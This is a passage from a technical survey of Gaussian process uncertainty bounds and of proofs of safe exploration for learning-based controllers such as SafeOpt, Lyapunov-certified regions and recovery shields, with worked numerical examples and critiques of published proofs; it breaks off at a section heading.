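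At τ = 0.001, the Lipschitz constant of 38 contributes only 0.04 to γ. Nearly all the rest is βω(τ), and most of that is slack. The proof allows σ to change by 0.049 over a distance of 0.001, although the posterior standard deviations at x and x' cannot differ by more than the prior standard deviation of g(x) − g(x'), which here is at most 0.001.

The 2021 restatement of the theorem mistakenly includes an extra factor τ in the Lipschitz constant of σ², so the allowance for σ shrinks like τ instead of √τ. The 2019 formula is safe because it omits this factor. The error is harmless in the example, but it makes the allowance too small for rough kernels such as the Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2, for which σ can change like √τ.

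### The case against norm-based bounds

The main complaint is that the RKHS norm and the maximum information gain are so hard to obtain in practice that control engineers substitute heuristic constants, which loses the guarantee. Lederer and colleagues add that a suitable bound B on the RKHS norm can be hard to determine even for a known function. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe have since resolved the problem with the information gain by using a log determinant instead, but the difficulty of choosing B remains.

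They also argue that norm-based bounds do not allow normally distributed noise. That is true of the 2010 bound by Srinivas and colleagues but not of Chowdhury and Gopalan's.

The third argument concerns the function space. The 2019 paper says that the RKHS of the squared exponential kernel contains only analytic functions, whereas draws from the prior make up all continuous functions. This is an overstatement, because draws from that prior are infinitely differentiable and so never include a function with a kink. Draws do come arbitrarily close to any continuous function with positive probability. But the theorem's 1 − δ is an average over draws, so it gives no guarantee for a particular function that draws only come close to. The user no longer has to know B but has to trust the whole prior, including the lengthscale and amplitude.

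### Data density and the posterior variance

With β growing so slowly, the width of the band depends mostly on σ, and the 2021 paper works out how much data it takes to make σ small. Suppose the kernel depends only on distance and decreases with it, and write k(ρ) for its value at distance ρ. If N data points lie within ρ of x, then

σ²(x) ≤ k(0) − k(ρ)² / (k(0) + λ/N).

The proof starts by dropping the data outside the ball, which can only increase the variance. For the remaining points, the subtracted term in the variance formula is at least ‖kₙ(x)‖² divided by the sum of λ and the largest eigenvalue of K. Each entry of kₙ(x) is at least k(ρ), and the eigenvalue is at most N·k(0).

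For a single measurement at distance 1, the formula gives the exact value from the example, σ = 0.80. As N grows, its value approaches 0.795, the limit below which repeated measurements at x = 0 could not reduce σ. With more data, the radius can be chosen. A larger ball counts more points, but the formula treats them all as if they lay on its edge. For 1,000 measurements spread evenly over the unit interval and an input in the middle, a radius of 0.1 counts 200 points and gives σ ≤ 0.10, while a radius of 0.014 counts about 27 points and gives σ ≤ 0.024.

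Lederer and colleagues compared their bounds with the exact variance at one input, averaged over 20 random datasets. For the Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2, the bound fell at the same rate as the true variance. For polynomial and neural network kernels, which need a more general version of the bound, it fell like 1/√n, while the true variance fell roughly like 1/n. Two earlier bounds levelled off at a constant as more data was added.

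Together, the two results show that the largest error over the whole set goes to zero with probability one if σ falls faster than 1/√(ln n) at every input. For the squared exponential kernel, Chowdhury and Gopalan's bound needs σ to fall faster than (ln n)^(−(d+1)/2), which is a much stronger condition in high dimensions. The data must get arbitrarily close to each input but need not surround it, since points along a line through it are enough.

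### Chaining

The union bound counts each grid point as a separate chance to fail, even though neighbouring values of a smooth function are almost equal, so β tends to infinity as the grid gets finer. In the one-observation example, a multiplier of 3.0 with no γ would cover the whole unit interval with 99% probability, by the same crossing count as before. The half-width at x = 1 would then be about 2.4 instead of 4.1.

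Chaining is a technique for exploiting this dependence. It uses a sequence of ever finer grids, the n-th with at most 2^(2ⁿ) points, and reaches each input from a common starting point by stepping from its nearest point on one grid to its nearest point on the next. Each step changes the function by a normal amount whose standard deviation is the kernel distance

d(s, t) = √(k(s, s) + k(t, t) − 2k(s, t)).

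Finer grids have many more possible steps, but the steps are smaller, so the total allowance for error stays finite for the usual kernels. The proof doesn't need a fixed grid spacing or a Lipschitz constant.

Liu and Kok (2026), in *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining*, first released in November 2025, turn this into an algorithm. They replace an analytic estimate in textbook chaining with a numerical integral, which cuts the leading factor from about 113 to about 2.1. *Optimization for Gaussian Processes via Chaining* (2015) had already applied chaining to the GP posterior, although Liu and Kok believe they are the first to use it in GP regression. *Stochastic Process Bandits* (2016) proved a matching lower bound, so chaining is tight up to constants for GPs.

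The 2015 work is also more useful for a safety certificate, because it bounds deviations under the posterior. Liu and Kok bound the expected maximum of the process under the prior, which does not bound |g − μ| or include a failure probability δ. Their second result includes a δ, but it bounds the difference between the function's values at a test input and one reference input. In the example, with x = 0 as the reference, it gives a half-width of 2.9 at x = 1 for δ = 0.01. The ordinary 99% posterior interval has a half-width of 2.05, and if the prior is right, no shorter interval has that probability given the data.

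The algorithm then departs from the theorem by centring the interval on the average of the noisy training targets in the nearest cell of the partition, instead of on the function's value at the reference input. It also fits the kernel to the same data, whereas the theorem assumes the kernel is given.

The evidence for these intervals is therefore empirical. Liu and Kok scored them on one synthetic and five real datasets by relative width, with a steep penalty if too few held-out targets fell inside, so lower scores are better. At the 99% level, the intervals scored 1.80 on the synthetic functions, against 3.63 for the grid bound and 3.95 for the norm-based bound of Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe. On torque data from a robot arm, their Matérn version scored 0.40 and the grid bound 0.56. On atmospheric CO₂ data, their squared exponential version scored 0.81, worse than the grid bound's 0.55. The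 score measures coverage of individual held-out points. This disadvantages the two older methods, whose bands are wider because they are uniform.

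## What the stated probability is a probability over

Norm-based and prior-based proofs both conclude that a bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, but they average over different quantities. If a robot arm is certified safe with probability 99%, the meaning of that figure depends on which quantities the proof treats as random and which it holds fixed. Up to five may be random: the noise in the training data, the true function g, the process noise during operation, the learner's random choices and the hyperparameters.

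### Five sources of chance

If the engineer collected the training data again on the same arm, the noise would be different. In norm-based proofs, only this noise and whatever depends on it, such as the inputs a learning controller chooses, are random. Prior-based proofs also treat g as random.

A safety claim also has to allow for the process noise during operation, which a bound on g does not limit.

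Some methods add randomness of their own. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025) draws functions from the posterior and bounds how many draws are needed for at least one to be close to the true dynamics everywhere, with high probability. If a single draw were close with probability 0.001, about 4,600 independent draws would give a 99% chance that at least one is. The remaining 1% risk comes from the computer's random numbers, so drawing more functions can reduce it without new data from the controlled system.

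The stated probability usually doesn't account for randomness in the hyperparameters. When an engineer fits the lengthscale to the training data, the kernel depends on the noise in that data, but the theorems assume a kernel fixed in advance. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* states that its results do not directly apply to fitted hyperparameters or to a distribution placed over them, and leaves the problem open. An engineer can partly remedy this by listing, say, 20 kernels before seeing the data and giving each a failure probability of δ/20. The engineer can then pick any of them after seeing the data, but needs a valid norm bound for every kernel on the list.

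### One function or an average over functions

In the frequentist reading, for every function that meets the assumptions, the bound must hold in at least 99% of the data sets that the function could produce. The Bayesian reading instead takes the data set as given, and 99% of the posterior probability lies on functions inside the band.

In *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) analysed the same algorithm under two assumptions about the unknown function. When the function is drawn from a known GP, their guarantee holds with high probability over such draws. In what they call the agnostic case, the function is arbitrary but has bounded RKHS norm, and the probability is only over the noise.

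A Bayesian example is *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (2026), which computes a set of safe states from one given data set. The smallest valid β is a quantile, under the posterior, of the largest error over all states and inputs, measured in posterior standard deviations. That quantile has no closed formula, so the paper uses the Borell–TIS inequality to bound it by the expected largest error plus √(2 ln(1/δ)). The resulting error bound holds for all states and inputs at once, but its probability of at least 1 − δ is still a probability under the posterior.

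If a posterior guarantee holds for every data set, it also holds on average over functions and data sets together, but it may not hold for each function. For Bayesian intervals in general, *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) likewise distinguishes average coverage, which can be checked with simulations that draw the parameter from the prior, from coverage at one fixed parameter.

### An interval that is right on average and wrong for one machine

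The one-observation example shows how large the difference can be. The 99% posterior interval for g(1) is the posterior mean ± 2.05. If g is drawn from the prior, this interval contains g(1) with probability exactly 99%.

The function of norm 3.43 from the first section equals 1 at x = 0 and −2 at x = 1. The posterior mean at x = 1 is about 0.60, give or take 0.06 from the noise, so the error is about 2.60. The interval would contain the true value only if the noise were more than nine standard deviations below zero, which has a probability of less than 10⁻¹⁸.

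If the next state must stay above −1.5, the controller approves the step to x = 1 whenever the lower end of the interval is above that limit. This happens for about 78% of data sets, and the machine violates the constraint every time. A norm-based bound with B = 4 would have a half-width of 6.2 at x = 1, so the controller would reject the step.

The failures are concentrated in a few of the functions drawn from the prior. For about 98.4% of draws, the interval covers g(1) in more than 99% of data sets, but for about 0.6% it does so in less than 1% of them. In a fleet of 10,000 machines whose dynamics followed the prior, about 100 intervals would be wrong. Most of those machines would get a wrong interval again if the engineer repeated the measurement.

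The pattern does not simply disappear with more data. Cox (1993), in *An Analysis of Bayesian Inference for Nonparametric Regression*, studied Bayesian regions for a whole function and found that their frequentist coverage tends to exceed the nominal level. But for almost every function drawn from the prior, coverage also comes arbitrarily close to zero at infinitely many sample sizes. This is compatible with correct average coverage because only a few functions have poor coverage at any one sample size, and those functions change as the sample grows.

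### The zero-one law

A frequentist bound for all functions of RKHS norm at most B almost surely does not apply to a function drawn from the prior. To see why, take N different inputs and let f be the column vector of a function's values there. If the function is in the RKHS, its squared norm is at least fᵀK⁻¹f, where K is the kernel matrix of the N inputs, because this is the smallest squared norm of any RKHS function with those values.

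For a draw from the prior, f is normal with covariance K, so fᵀK⁻¹f is a sum of N squared independent standard normal variables. Its mean is N. With B = 2, the squared norm may be at most 4. About 5% of draws still satisfy this limit at 10 inputs, and about 5 in 100,000 satisfy it at 20. Every further input adds another square, so the sum eventually exceeds any finite limit with probability one. (This assumes that K is always invertible, as it is for the squared exponential and Matérn kernels.)

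Driscoll proved a more general statement in 1973, which *Scale estimation and rate-unbiasedness for Gaussian processes under smoothness misspecification* (2021) describes as a case of an earlier zero-one law by Kallianpur. Kanagawa and colleagues give a version for continuous draws on a compact set of inputs. If a second RKHS contains the kernel's own RKHS, a draw lies in the second space with probability either zero or one.

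The test adds up the squared norms, measured in the second space, of the functions in an orthonormal basis of the kernel's own RKHS. If the sum is finite, draws lie in the second space with probability one. If the second space is the kernel's own RKHS, every basis function has norm 1, so the sum is infinite unless the space is finite-dimensional.

For the squared exponential kernel, Kanagawa and colleagues construct a family of spaces that are larger than the RKHS but arbitrarily close to it, and all of them contain the draws from the Gaussian process. For Matérn kernels the gap is wider and grows with the number of inputs d. *Convergence Types and Rates in Generic Karhunen-Loève Expansions* (2014) shows that draws are about d/2 derivatives less smooth than functions in the RKHS. For the pendulum, which has three inputs (two state components and one torque), the difference is about 1.5 derivatives.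 *Gaussian Processes with Sample Paths in Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces* (Karvonen, 2026) extends Driscoll's theorem to a wider class of function spaces, whose norms need not come from an inner product.

Kanagawa and colleagues see no contradiction between the two modelling assumptions, because RKHS functions can approximate a draw from the Gaussian process well and the posterior mean converges at the same optimal rate in both analyses. This argument is convincing for estimation, but a certificate needs a bound B that holds for the function itself, and a good approximation does not supply one.

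The two guarantees cannot simply be combined, and an engineer who assumes a norm bound but takes β from a prior-based proof has neither. The functions that a norm-based theorem covers have probability zero under the Gaussian process prior, so a 99% guarantee over draws from that prior could hold even if the bound failed for every function in the RKHS.

A norm-based bound can validly be applied to a draw from a GP by using two kernels. In three dimensions, a draw from a GP with a Matérn kernel of ν = 5/2 lies in the RKHS of the rougher Matérn kernel of ν = 1/2. An engineer could run the regression with the rougher kernel and choose B so that a draw's norm in that RKHS exceeds B with probability at most 0.5%. A norm-based bound with δ = 0.5% would then hold with an overall probability of at least 99%. The band would be wider, and the probability would again be an average over the prior.

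### Adding up failure probabilities

A uniform bound holds throughout the run with probability at least 1 − δ, so the probability that it fails for any of the safety checks that rely on it is at most δ, however many checks the controller makes.

Separate bounds at each step are much weaker than a single bound that covers all steps. If each of 100 steps has its own 99% bound and the failures are independent, all 100 bounds hold with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Without independence, only the union bound is available, and its lower bound of 1 − 100 × 0.01 = 0 guarantees nothing. The probability would still be 99% if all the failures coincided, but that would need proof.

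| δ at each step | 100 steps, independent failures | 100 steps, union bound | Multiplier for one normal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.37 | 0 | 2.58 |
| 0.001 | 0.905 | 0.90 | 3.29 |
| 0.0001 | 0.990 | 0.99 | 3.89 |

Whether errors are independent across steps makes a large difference only when the guarantee is poor anyway. A usable guarantee over 100 steps needs a small δ at each step. For normal errors, this widens the bounds by only about half, as the multiplier on the standard deviation rises from 2.58 to 3.89.

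Some methods guarantee safety only for each time step separately. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) treats a candidate as safe if the upper confidence bound of its safety function is high enough. Because this rule is optimistic, the guaranteed probability of safety at each step is below one half. If each step were safe with probability 0.4, independently of the others, ten steps would all be safe with probability about 0.0001. The paper defends the rule on the practical ground that in many applications a good share of candidates is safe even under random search. Scampicchio and colleagues make a related criticism of a predictive control heuristic that cuts off the GP's uncertainty at a fixed bound. They consider it reliable for predictions one step ahead, but it does not guarantee closed-loop safety because nobody has established how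 likely the true function is to lie within the bound.

Retraining also adds to the count, except with the self-normalised bound, whose single δ covers every sample size as long as the kernel stays the same. Other bounds need a share of δ for each model. If the number of models T is known in advance, Teutsch and colleagues allow equal shares of δ/T instead of shares proportional to 1/t², which cover an unlimited number of models. With δ = 0.01 and T = 100, the hundredth model gets 0.0001 under the equal split and 0.0000006 under the 1/t² split. The usual normal tail bound then gives multipliers of 4.3 and 5.4 respectively, compared with 3.0 for a single model. A new payload changes g itself, so data from before and after the change do not belong to one run, and the new function needs its own δ.

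Beckers, Umlauft and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Gaussian Process based Tracking Control of Lagrangian Systems*, bound the model error for n outputs with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ. They justify the product by saying that the noise is uncorrelated. If the noise is also jointly normal and the engineer fixes the training inputs in advance, failures of the bound in different outputs are independent. But in data from a moving arm, a disturbance at one joint changes the later positions and so the training inputs for all the joints. The failures then have a common cause, and the product no longer follows.

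The union bound gives 1 − nδ without assuming independence. For seven joints and δ = 0.01, this is 0.930, compared with 0.932 from the product, so there is little reason to make that assumption. The lemma has a more serious gap. Beckers and colleagues assume normal noise, but they take their bound from the 2010 theorem by Srinivas and colleagues, which requires bounded noise.

The risk from process noise has to be counted separately because it grows with time. Suppose that, as long as the model bound holds, a disturbance pushes the arm out of the safe region with probability at most 0.0001 at each step. Over 100 steps, this adds up to at most 1%. If the model bound fails with probability at most δ = 0.01, the arm stays safe for all 100 steps with probability at least 98%. Over 10,000 steps, the model bound's failure probability is still at most 1%, but the union bound for process noise reaches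 100%.

### One machine and one data set

Under the frequentist reading, the engineer can say before collecting data that, if B and R are right, the procedure has at most a 1% chance of producing a wrong band for this machine. Once the data are in, the band either contains g or does not, and the 99% describes the procedure. Sometimes the data even show that a particular band is wrong. If the measurement at x = 0 were 3 instead of 1, the self-normalised band for B = 2 would run from about 2.4 to 3.5 there, although no function of norm at most 2 can exceed 2. The theorem would still be true, because such data are extremely rare under its assumptions, and the engineer should conclude that B or R is wrong.

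Under the Bayesian reading, the engineer can say that, given this data set, g lies inside the band with probability 99%. Most people want this kind of statement, and it concerns the machine at hand, but it depends on the prior. If the engineer built the prior from many similar machines, the 1% can be a real failure rate across the fleet. If the prior is a standard kernel chosen for convenience, the 1% is a degree of belief that the engineer may not hold.

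Neither reading counts the chance that its assumptions are false. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that algorithms of this type cannot currently be guaranteed safe in practice as long as their safety relies on a numerical bound on the RKHS norm. If an engineer thinks there is a 5% chance that B is too small, reducing δ from 1% to 0.01% lowers the upper bound on the total risk from about 6% to about 5% and widens the band.

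## Proofs that exploration stays inside a certified safe set

A uniform error bound describes how wrong a controller's model can be, but the controller still has to choose where to collect data. Most proofs of safe exploration use the same loop, with a single uniform bound covering every iteration. Engineers first specify a small set of states or settings that they already know to be safe. The controller then acts only where the worst case within the error bound is safe, adds the new measurement to the GP and recomputes the bound. The bound usually tightens, so more actions pass the check and the safe set grows.

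### SafeOpt

The simplest instance is SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui, Alkis Gotovos, Joel Burdick and Andreas Krause published in 2015. It tunes a setting x, such as a controller gain, over a finite list of values and involves no dynamics. Each trial returns a noisy measurement of the performance f(x), which must never fall below zero. The user has to supply an initial set S₀ of safe settings, as *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023) explains.

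SafeOpt keeps a lower limit and an upper limit on f(x) for every setting. They come from μ ± βσ, and new data can only tighten them. The algorithm also needs a Lipschitz constant L for f. In each round it sorts the settings by three rules:

- A setting x' is safe if some setting x in the previous safe set has a lower limit of at least L·|x − x'|.
- A safe setting x is an expander if its upper limit is at least L·|x − x'| for some x' outside the safe set, so that a good result at x could certify x'.
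- A safe setting is a maximiser if its upper limit is at least as high as the best lower limit in the safe set, so that it might be the optimum.

SafeOpt then tries whichever expander or maximiser has the widest interval. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) adapts these rules to a performance function that changes over time.

For example, suppose the candidate gains are multiples of 0.1, L is 2, and the limits at gain 0 are 0.5 and 0.9. The lower limit certifies gains up to 0.2, because f can fall by at most 0.4 between 0 and 0.2. The upper limit is high enough that further trials at gain 0 could still certify gains of 0.3 and 0.4, so gain 0 is an expander. If later trials narrow the limits to 0.50 and 0.55, gain 0 can never certify gains above 0.2 and stops being an expander.

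The proof that SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting is by induction. S₀ is safe by assumption. If the error bound holds, f(x) is at least its lower limit, and f(x') is lower than f(x) by at most L·|x − x'|, so every setting that the first rule adds is also safe.

*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) also proves convergence, for a version of SafeOpt with several constraints. While the safe set stays the same, settings can leave the lists of expanders and maximisers but not join them, so each trial adds information about the same shrinking list. Because the total information gain grows slowly, the interval for every setting on the list becomes narrower than a chosen accuracy ε after a finite number of trials. By then the safe set must have grown if knowing f to within ε is enough to enlarge it. SafeOpt therefore gets within ε of the best setting that it can reach from S₀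 through such enlargements.

That setting may be far from the best one overall. If the safe settings form disconnected regions, SafeOpt cannot move from one region to another. *BOATS* (2024) points out this difficulty for initial sets that miss some of the regions.

The constant L is another input that users rarely know. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) drops it and classifies settings using only the GP limits. The survey *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021) describes further variants, including StageOpt, which first expands the safe set and then optimises.

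### A Lyapunov function as the test of safety

In a dynamical system, an action can be harmless at first and still lead to a state from which no controller can recover. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore base safety on the region of attraction of a control policy π. A system that starts in this set of states and follows π stays in the set and eventually reaches the goal, which they place at the origin.

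One way to prove that a set has this property is to use a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the origin and positive everywhere else. For a mechanical system, the energy is a natural candidate. Let V(c) be the set of states where v is at most c. If every step from a state in V(c), other than the origin, reduces v, then the state can never leave V(c) and must approach the origin.

The next state depends on the unknown g, so the controller checks the worst case. If μ(x, u) is the predicted next state and L_v a Lipschitz constant of v, then v at the true next state is at most

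v̄(x, u) = v(μ(x, u)) + L_v βσ(x, u).

Nobody can check infinitely many states, so the algorithm uses a grid that has a point within distance τ of every state. Moving from a state to its grid point changes v(x) by at most L_v τ. It also changes the next state, and with it the next value of v, by at most L_v L_f(1 + L_π)τ, where L_f and L_π are Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the policy. The check at each grid point in V(c) therefore includes a margin:

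v̄(x, π(x)) < v(x) − L_Δτ, with L_Δ = L_v(1 + L_f(1 + L_π)).

If every grid point passes, V(c) is a region of attraction with probability at least 1 − δ. The algorithm searches for the policy with the largest certified V(c).

As a one-dimensional example, let the true system be x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) with the policy u = −0.5x, so that the state halves at each step. Take v(x) = |x|, and suppose that the posterior mean is exactly right and βσ is 0.1 everywhere. Then L_Δ is 2.5, and a grid point passes the check if |x| > 0.2 + 5τ. For τ = 0.01, states with |x| > 0.25 pass and those closer to the origin fail. An infinitely fine grid would only reduce this threshold to 0.2.

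The initial safe set has to fill that gap. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that a starting controller stabilises the system near the origin, and they treat the decrease condition as known to hold there for its actions. Taken literally, the condition cannot hold very close to the origin, where v(x) is smaller than the margin and v would have to become negative. The result still makes sense if the grid check guarantees only that the state gets close to the origin, and the starting controller then stabilises it there.

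### Exploratory actions and the exploration theorem

A policy that always drives the state toward the origin yields little data about other actions. The algorithm therefore also allows any action u at a state x in V(c) if v̄(x, u) ≤ c. Such an action may increase v, as long as the next state still lies in V(c), where π can take over. In the example with c = 1, the policy applies −0.25 at x = 0.5, but the controller may explore with any input up to 0.4. The algorithm chooses the permitted state-action pair whose next value of v is most uncertain.

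The exploration theorem assumes that g has RKHS norm at most B, that the noise is sub-Gaussian, that the controller observes the full state, and that the user knows the Lipschitz constants and a Lyapunov function. It also assumes that states and actions come from a finite grid and that the controller can drive the machine to any state it selects. With probability at least 1 − δ, the certified set then stays inside the true region of attraction in every round, and no exploratory action leads out of that region. After finitely many measurements, the controller can also safely try every state-action pair that an oracle that knew the next value of v to within ε could certify from the same starting set.

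This part of the theorem is mostly of theoretical interest. It requires a number of measurements proportional to the number of grid state-action pairs the oracle can reach, and 40,000 grid states with ten actions can make this factor 400,000. The printed requirement also falls as L_v rises, which looks like a mistake, because doubling v doubles every interval and makes an accuracy of ε harder to reach. The theorem also assumes that the algorithm finds the best policy in each round, a problem that Berkenkamp and colleagues call intractable in general.

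The simulation uses a simplified algorithm without the exploration guarantee. The policy is a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and the Lyapunov function is the total future cost. Gradient descent trains the policy on the expected cost plus a penalty for violating the decrease condition. The algorithm then computes the largest region V(c) for the trained policy. If this region shrinks, the user can return to the previous policy.

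The test system is the pendulum from the first section, whose torque limit makes it fall beyond a certain angle. The GP combines a linear and a Matérn kernel, and the starting policy is the optimal one for the inaccurate linear model. After 50 data points, the certified region was much larger than at the start and lay inside the true region of attraction. The pendulum never fell during learning, and the final policy performed far better than the first. However, the simulation used the heuristic β = 2, and Berkenkamp and colleagues report no failure rate over repeated runs, so their result demonstrates the algorithm but does not test the failure bound δ.

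### Guaranteed exploration with known dynamics

In *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024) removed the measurement count's dependence on a grid, but for a different problem. They assume known dynamics and an unknown safety constraint q(x) ≥ 0, as when a car has to find out where the obstacles are. The GP learns q from noisy measurements at the states the machine visits.

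A machine must travel safely to each place it measures. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) already required a safe path to each new state and a safe path back for systems with finitely many states. Prajapat and colleagues impose the same requirement on continuous trajectories. Every planned trajectory must start in a known safe set and return to it within a fixed time, and the lower limit on q must be non-negative throughout. The machine may then measure at any point on such a trajectory where the interval for q is at least ε wide. It does not have to find the most uncertain point, which might be far away.

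The bound on the number of measurements n follows from a short calculation. Each interval is at most 2βσ wide and each measurement is taken where the width is at least ε, so nε² is at most the sum of 4β²σ² over all measurements. The information gain limits the sum of the σ², which gives

n ≤ Cβ²γₙ/ε², with C = 8/ln(1 + 1/R²).

It does not contain a grid size. The count is finite only if β²γₙ grows more slowly than n. For a Matérn kernel in d dimensions, the known growth rates of γₙ imply that this requires ν > d/2, so the common choice ν = 5/2 fails with five or more state variables.

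β needs a correction. Both Prajapat and colleagues and Berkenkamp and colleagues use β = B + 4R√(γₙ + 1 + ln(1/δ)) and set λ to R². With that λ, the noise term of the self-normalised bound does not shrink with R, so the printed β can be too small when the noise is low. For example, with R = 0.1, B = 0.1, δ = 0.01, Gaussian noise and a true function that is zero everywhere, the confidence band computed with the printed β has a probability of about 17% of missing the function at the measured input after one measurement. Using the self-normalised β repairs the proofs but raises the limit on n, from about 56,000 to about 280,000 for B = 2, R = 0.1, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and an information gain of 20.

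When no informative trajectory is left, the machine has certified every state it could reach and return from while keeping q at or above ε. This guarantee holds only if the machine can get arbitrarily close to the edge of its certified set and still turn back. Prajapat and colleagues give the counterexample of a pendulum that can only rotate one way and so cannot avoid an obstacle once it is close enough to detect it. They show that locally controllable systems, which include many cars and drones, do not have this problem.

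Full exploration is often wasteful, so a variant of the method explores only as far as necessary to reach a goal. This variant has been demonstrated on a car model.

### Handing over to a backup controller

A different approach leaves the learned policy unrestricted and checks only whether a trusted controller could still bring the machine back to safety. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) uses a related idea in predictive control, where each plan must end in a safe set. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses the recovery check as a shield around a neural network policy.

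Before each action, the shield predicts what happens if the network acts once and a linear backup controller takes over for the next N steps. The method builds an ellipsoid for each predicted state from the GP's mean and covariance. If all the ellipsoids lie in the safe region and the last one lies in a set that the state never leaves under the backup controller, the network may act; otherwise, the backup controller acts. Each check may fail with probability εₜ, and these probabilities add up over the run.

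The user must provide both the backup controller and its invariant set. The theorem also assumes Lipschitz dynamics, a well-calibrated GP, and predicted distributions close enough to normal that their higher moments do not matter.

In tests on ten simulated tasks, with five runs per task, the shield had a measured safety probability of 1.000 on every task at the end of training. The table compares it on four tasks with CPO and PPO-Lag, two learning methods that limit only the expected amount of constraint violation and need no backup controller.

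| Task | GP shield: return / safety | CPO: return / safety | PPO-Lag: return / safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole with a target speed | 30.7 / 1.000 | 152.0 / 0.980 | 171.0 / 0.811 |
| Mountain car | 91.3 / 1.000 | −30.4 / 0.995 | 73.2 / 0.884 |
| Obstacle course 2 | 22.9 / 1.000 | 15.3 / 0.939 | 34.2 / 0.000 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 1,000 / 1.000 | 1,005 / 0.976 | 624 / 0.000 |

The Hopper result provides little evidence about learning, because the shield overrode the network at every step. The robot has 11 state variables, and its invariant set was tiny compared with its normal range of movement. Goodall and Belardinelli checked that set with 256 simulated runs per candidate size. Even 256 runs without a failure only show, with 99% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1.8%.

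Violations occurred early in training, before the GP was well calibrated. The theorem assumes calibration from the start, so it does not cover this early period, when safe exploration matters most.

The proof also has a gap because the ellipsoids are too small. The shield takes their radius from the normal distribution of a single variable, with a default of 3.82 standard deviations for εₜ = 0.0001. An ellipsoid of that radius leaves out 0.56% of the probability of a normal distribution in four dimensions, and about 20% in the Hopper's 11 dimensions. The right radius for four dimensions would be 4.85, and a recovery over many steps needs a larger one still, because every ellipsoid must contain the state. The radius also omits the multiplier β from the calibration assumption. The proof as it stands therefore does not establish the theoretical safety levels, such as 0.98 for the cart-pole over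 200 steps.

The normality assumption is doubtful too. When Goodall and Belardinelli tested it on the obstacle courses, the predicted distributions failed at every step from 12 to 20. They consider the departures from normality small and mostly negligible. But each test used only 5,000 samples, and an event of probability 0.0001 occurs on average once in 10,000, so the tests provide little evidence about the tails on which the shield depends.

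Some controllers can violate their own safety condition. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) uses a worst-case Lyapunov condition much like the one above, but adds a slack variable s ≥ 0 to the right-hand side and penalizes its use. The controller then has a feasible input whenever the input limits allow one. When s is positive, however, v may not decrease as required, and the certificate no longer covers that step.

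### Errors in the initial set, the Lyapunov function and the grid

If the initial set S₀ is wrong, the induction has no valid first step. SafeOpt may then violate the constraint in its very first trial, but a bad setting in S₀ does not certify any of its neighbours, because S₀ gives it a lower limit of only zero. In the method of Berkenkamp and colleagues, one wrong entry can invalidate the whole region V(c), because a trajectory that starts anywhere in the region may pass through the bad state and escape. Neither algorithm removes members of S₀ when the data contradict them. An engineer can still use the contradiction as a warning, since the lower limit then exceeds the upper one.

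A poor Lyapunov function can shrink the region the algorithm certifies, but it does not compromise safety, because the algorithm verifies the decrease before relying on it. For example, a system with two state variables in which x₁ becomes 0.5x₁ + 2x₂ and x₂ becomes 0.5x₂ always converges to the origin, but its distance from the origin grows from 1 to 2.06 in the first step from (0, 1). With that distance as v, the algorithm cannot certify any region, however much data it has. With x₁² + 10x₂² as v, which falls at every step, it can certify the whole plane.

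The future cost that Berkenkamp and colleagues use as v can fail in a similar way if it discounts later costs. With a discount factor of 0.9, v falls only where the immediate cost exceeds a tenth of v.

A coarse grid also reduces coverage as long as the check includes the margin. In the one-dimensional example, the region that the starting controller must cover grows from 0.25 to 0.7 when τ rises from 0.01 to 0.1. SafeOpt can get stuck entirely. For example, if f(0) is 0.5, L is 2 and the candidate gains are 0.3 apart, it can never use gain 0 to certify the neighbouring gain. Leaving out the margin would avoid the loss of coverage, but then the check could miss increases in v between grid points.

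Refining the grid soon becomes impossible because the Lyapunov check has to evaluate every point, whereas the grid in the prior-based error bounds was only used for counting. Suppose each state variable runs from −1 to 1, τ is 0.01, and distance is the sum of absolute differences, as in Berkenkamp and colleagues. A regular grid over q variables then needs (q/τ)^q points.

| State variables | Example | Grid points | Time at a million checks per second |
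|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Pendulum | 40,000 | 0.04 seconds |
| 4 | Cart-pole | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 7 hours |
| 6 | Drone moving in a vertical plane | 4.7 × 10¹⁶ | about 1,500 years |

Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that the check need not run in real time, since the machine can keep using its last certified policy while the check runs. That helps with the cart-pole but not with the drone, for which they suggest a grid with fine spacing only where the check needs it. Prajapat and colleagues avoid the grid by solving an optimal control problem for each new trajectory. If the solver misses an existing solution, exploration ends too early, but the machine remains safe.

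## Proofs over many time steps and the spread of model uncertainty

A controller that plans a trajectory has to predict several steps ahead, but a uniform error bound limits the error of a single step. In model predictive control (MPC), the controller plans a sequence of inputs over a fixed number of future steps, called the horizon. It applies the first input, measures the new state and plans again. The first prediction starts from a known state, but the predicted next state is uncertain because it depends on the unknown g, so the GP has to make the second prediction at an uncertain input. The same g also acts at every step, so the errors at different steps are related.

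### One drift or twenty-five

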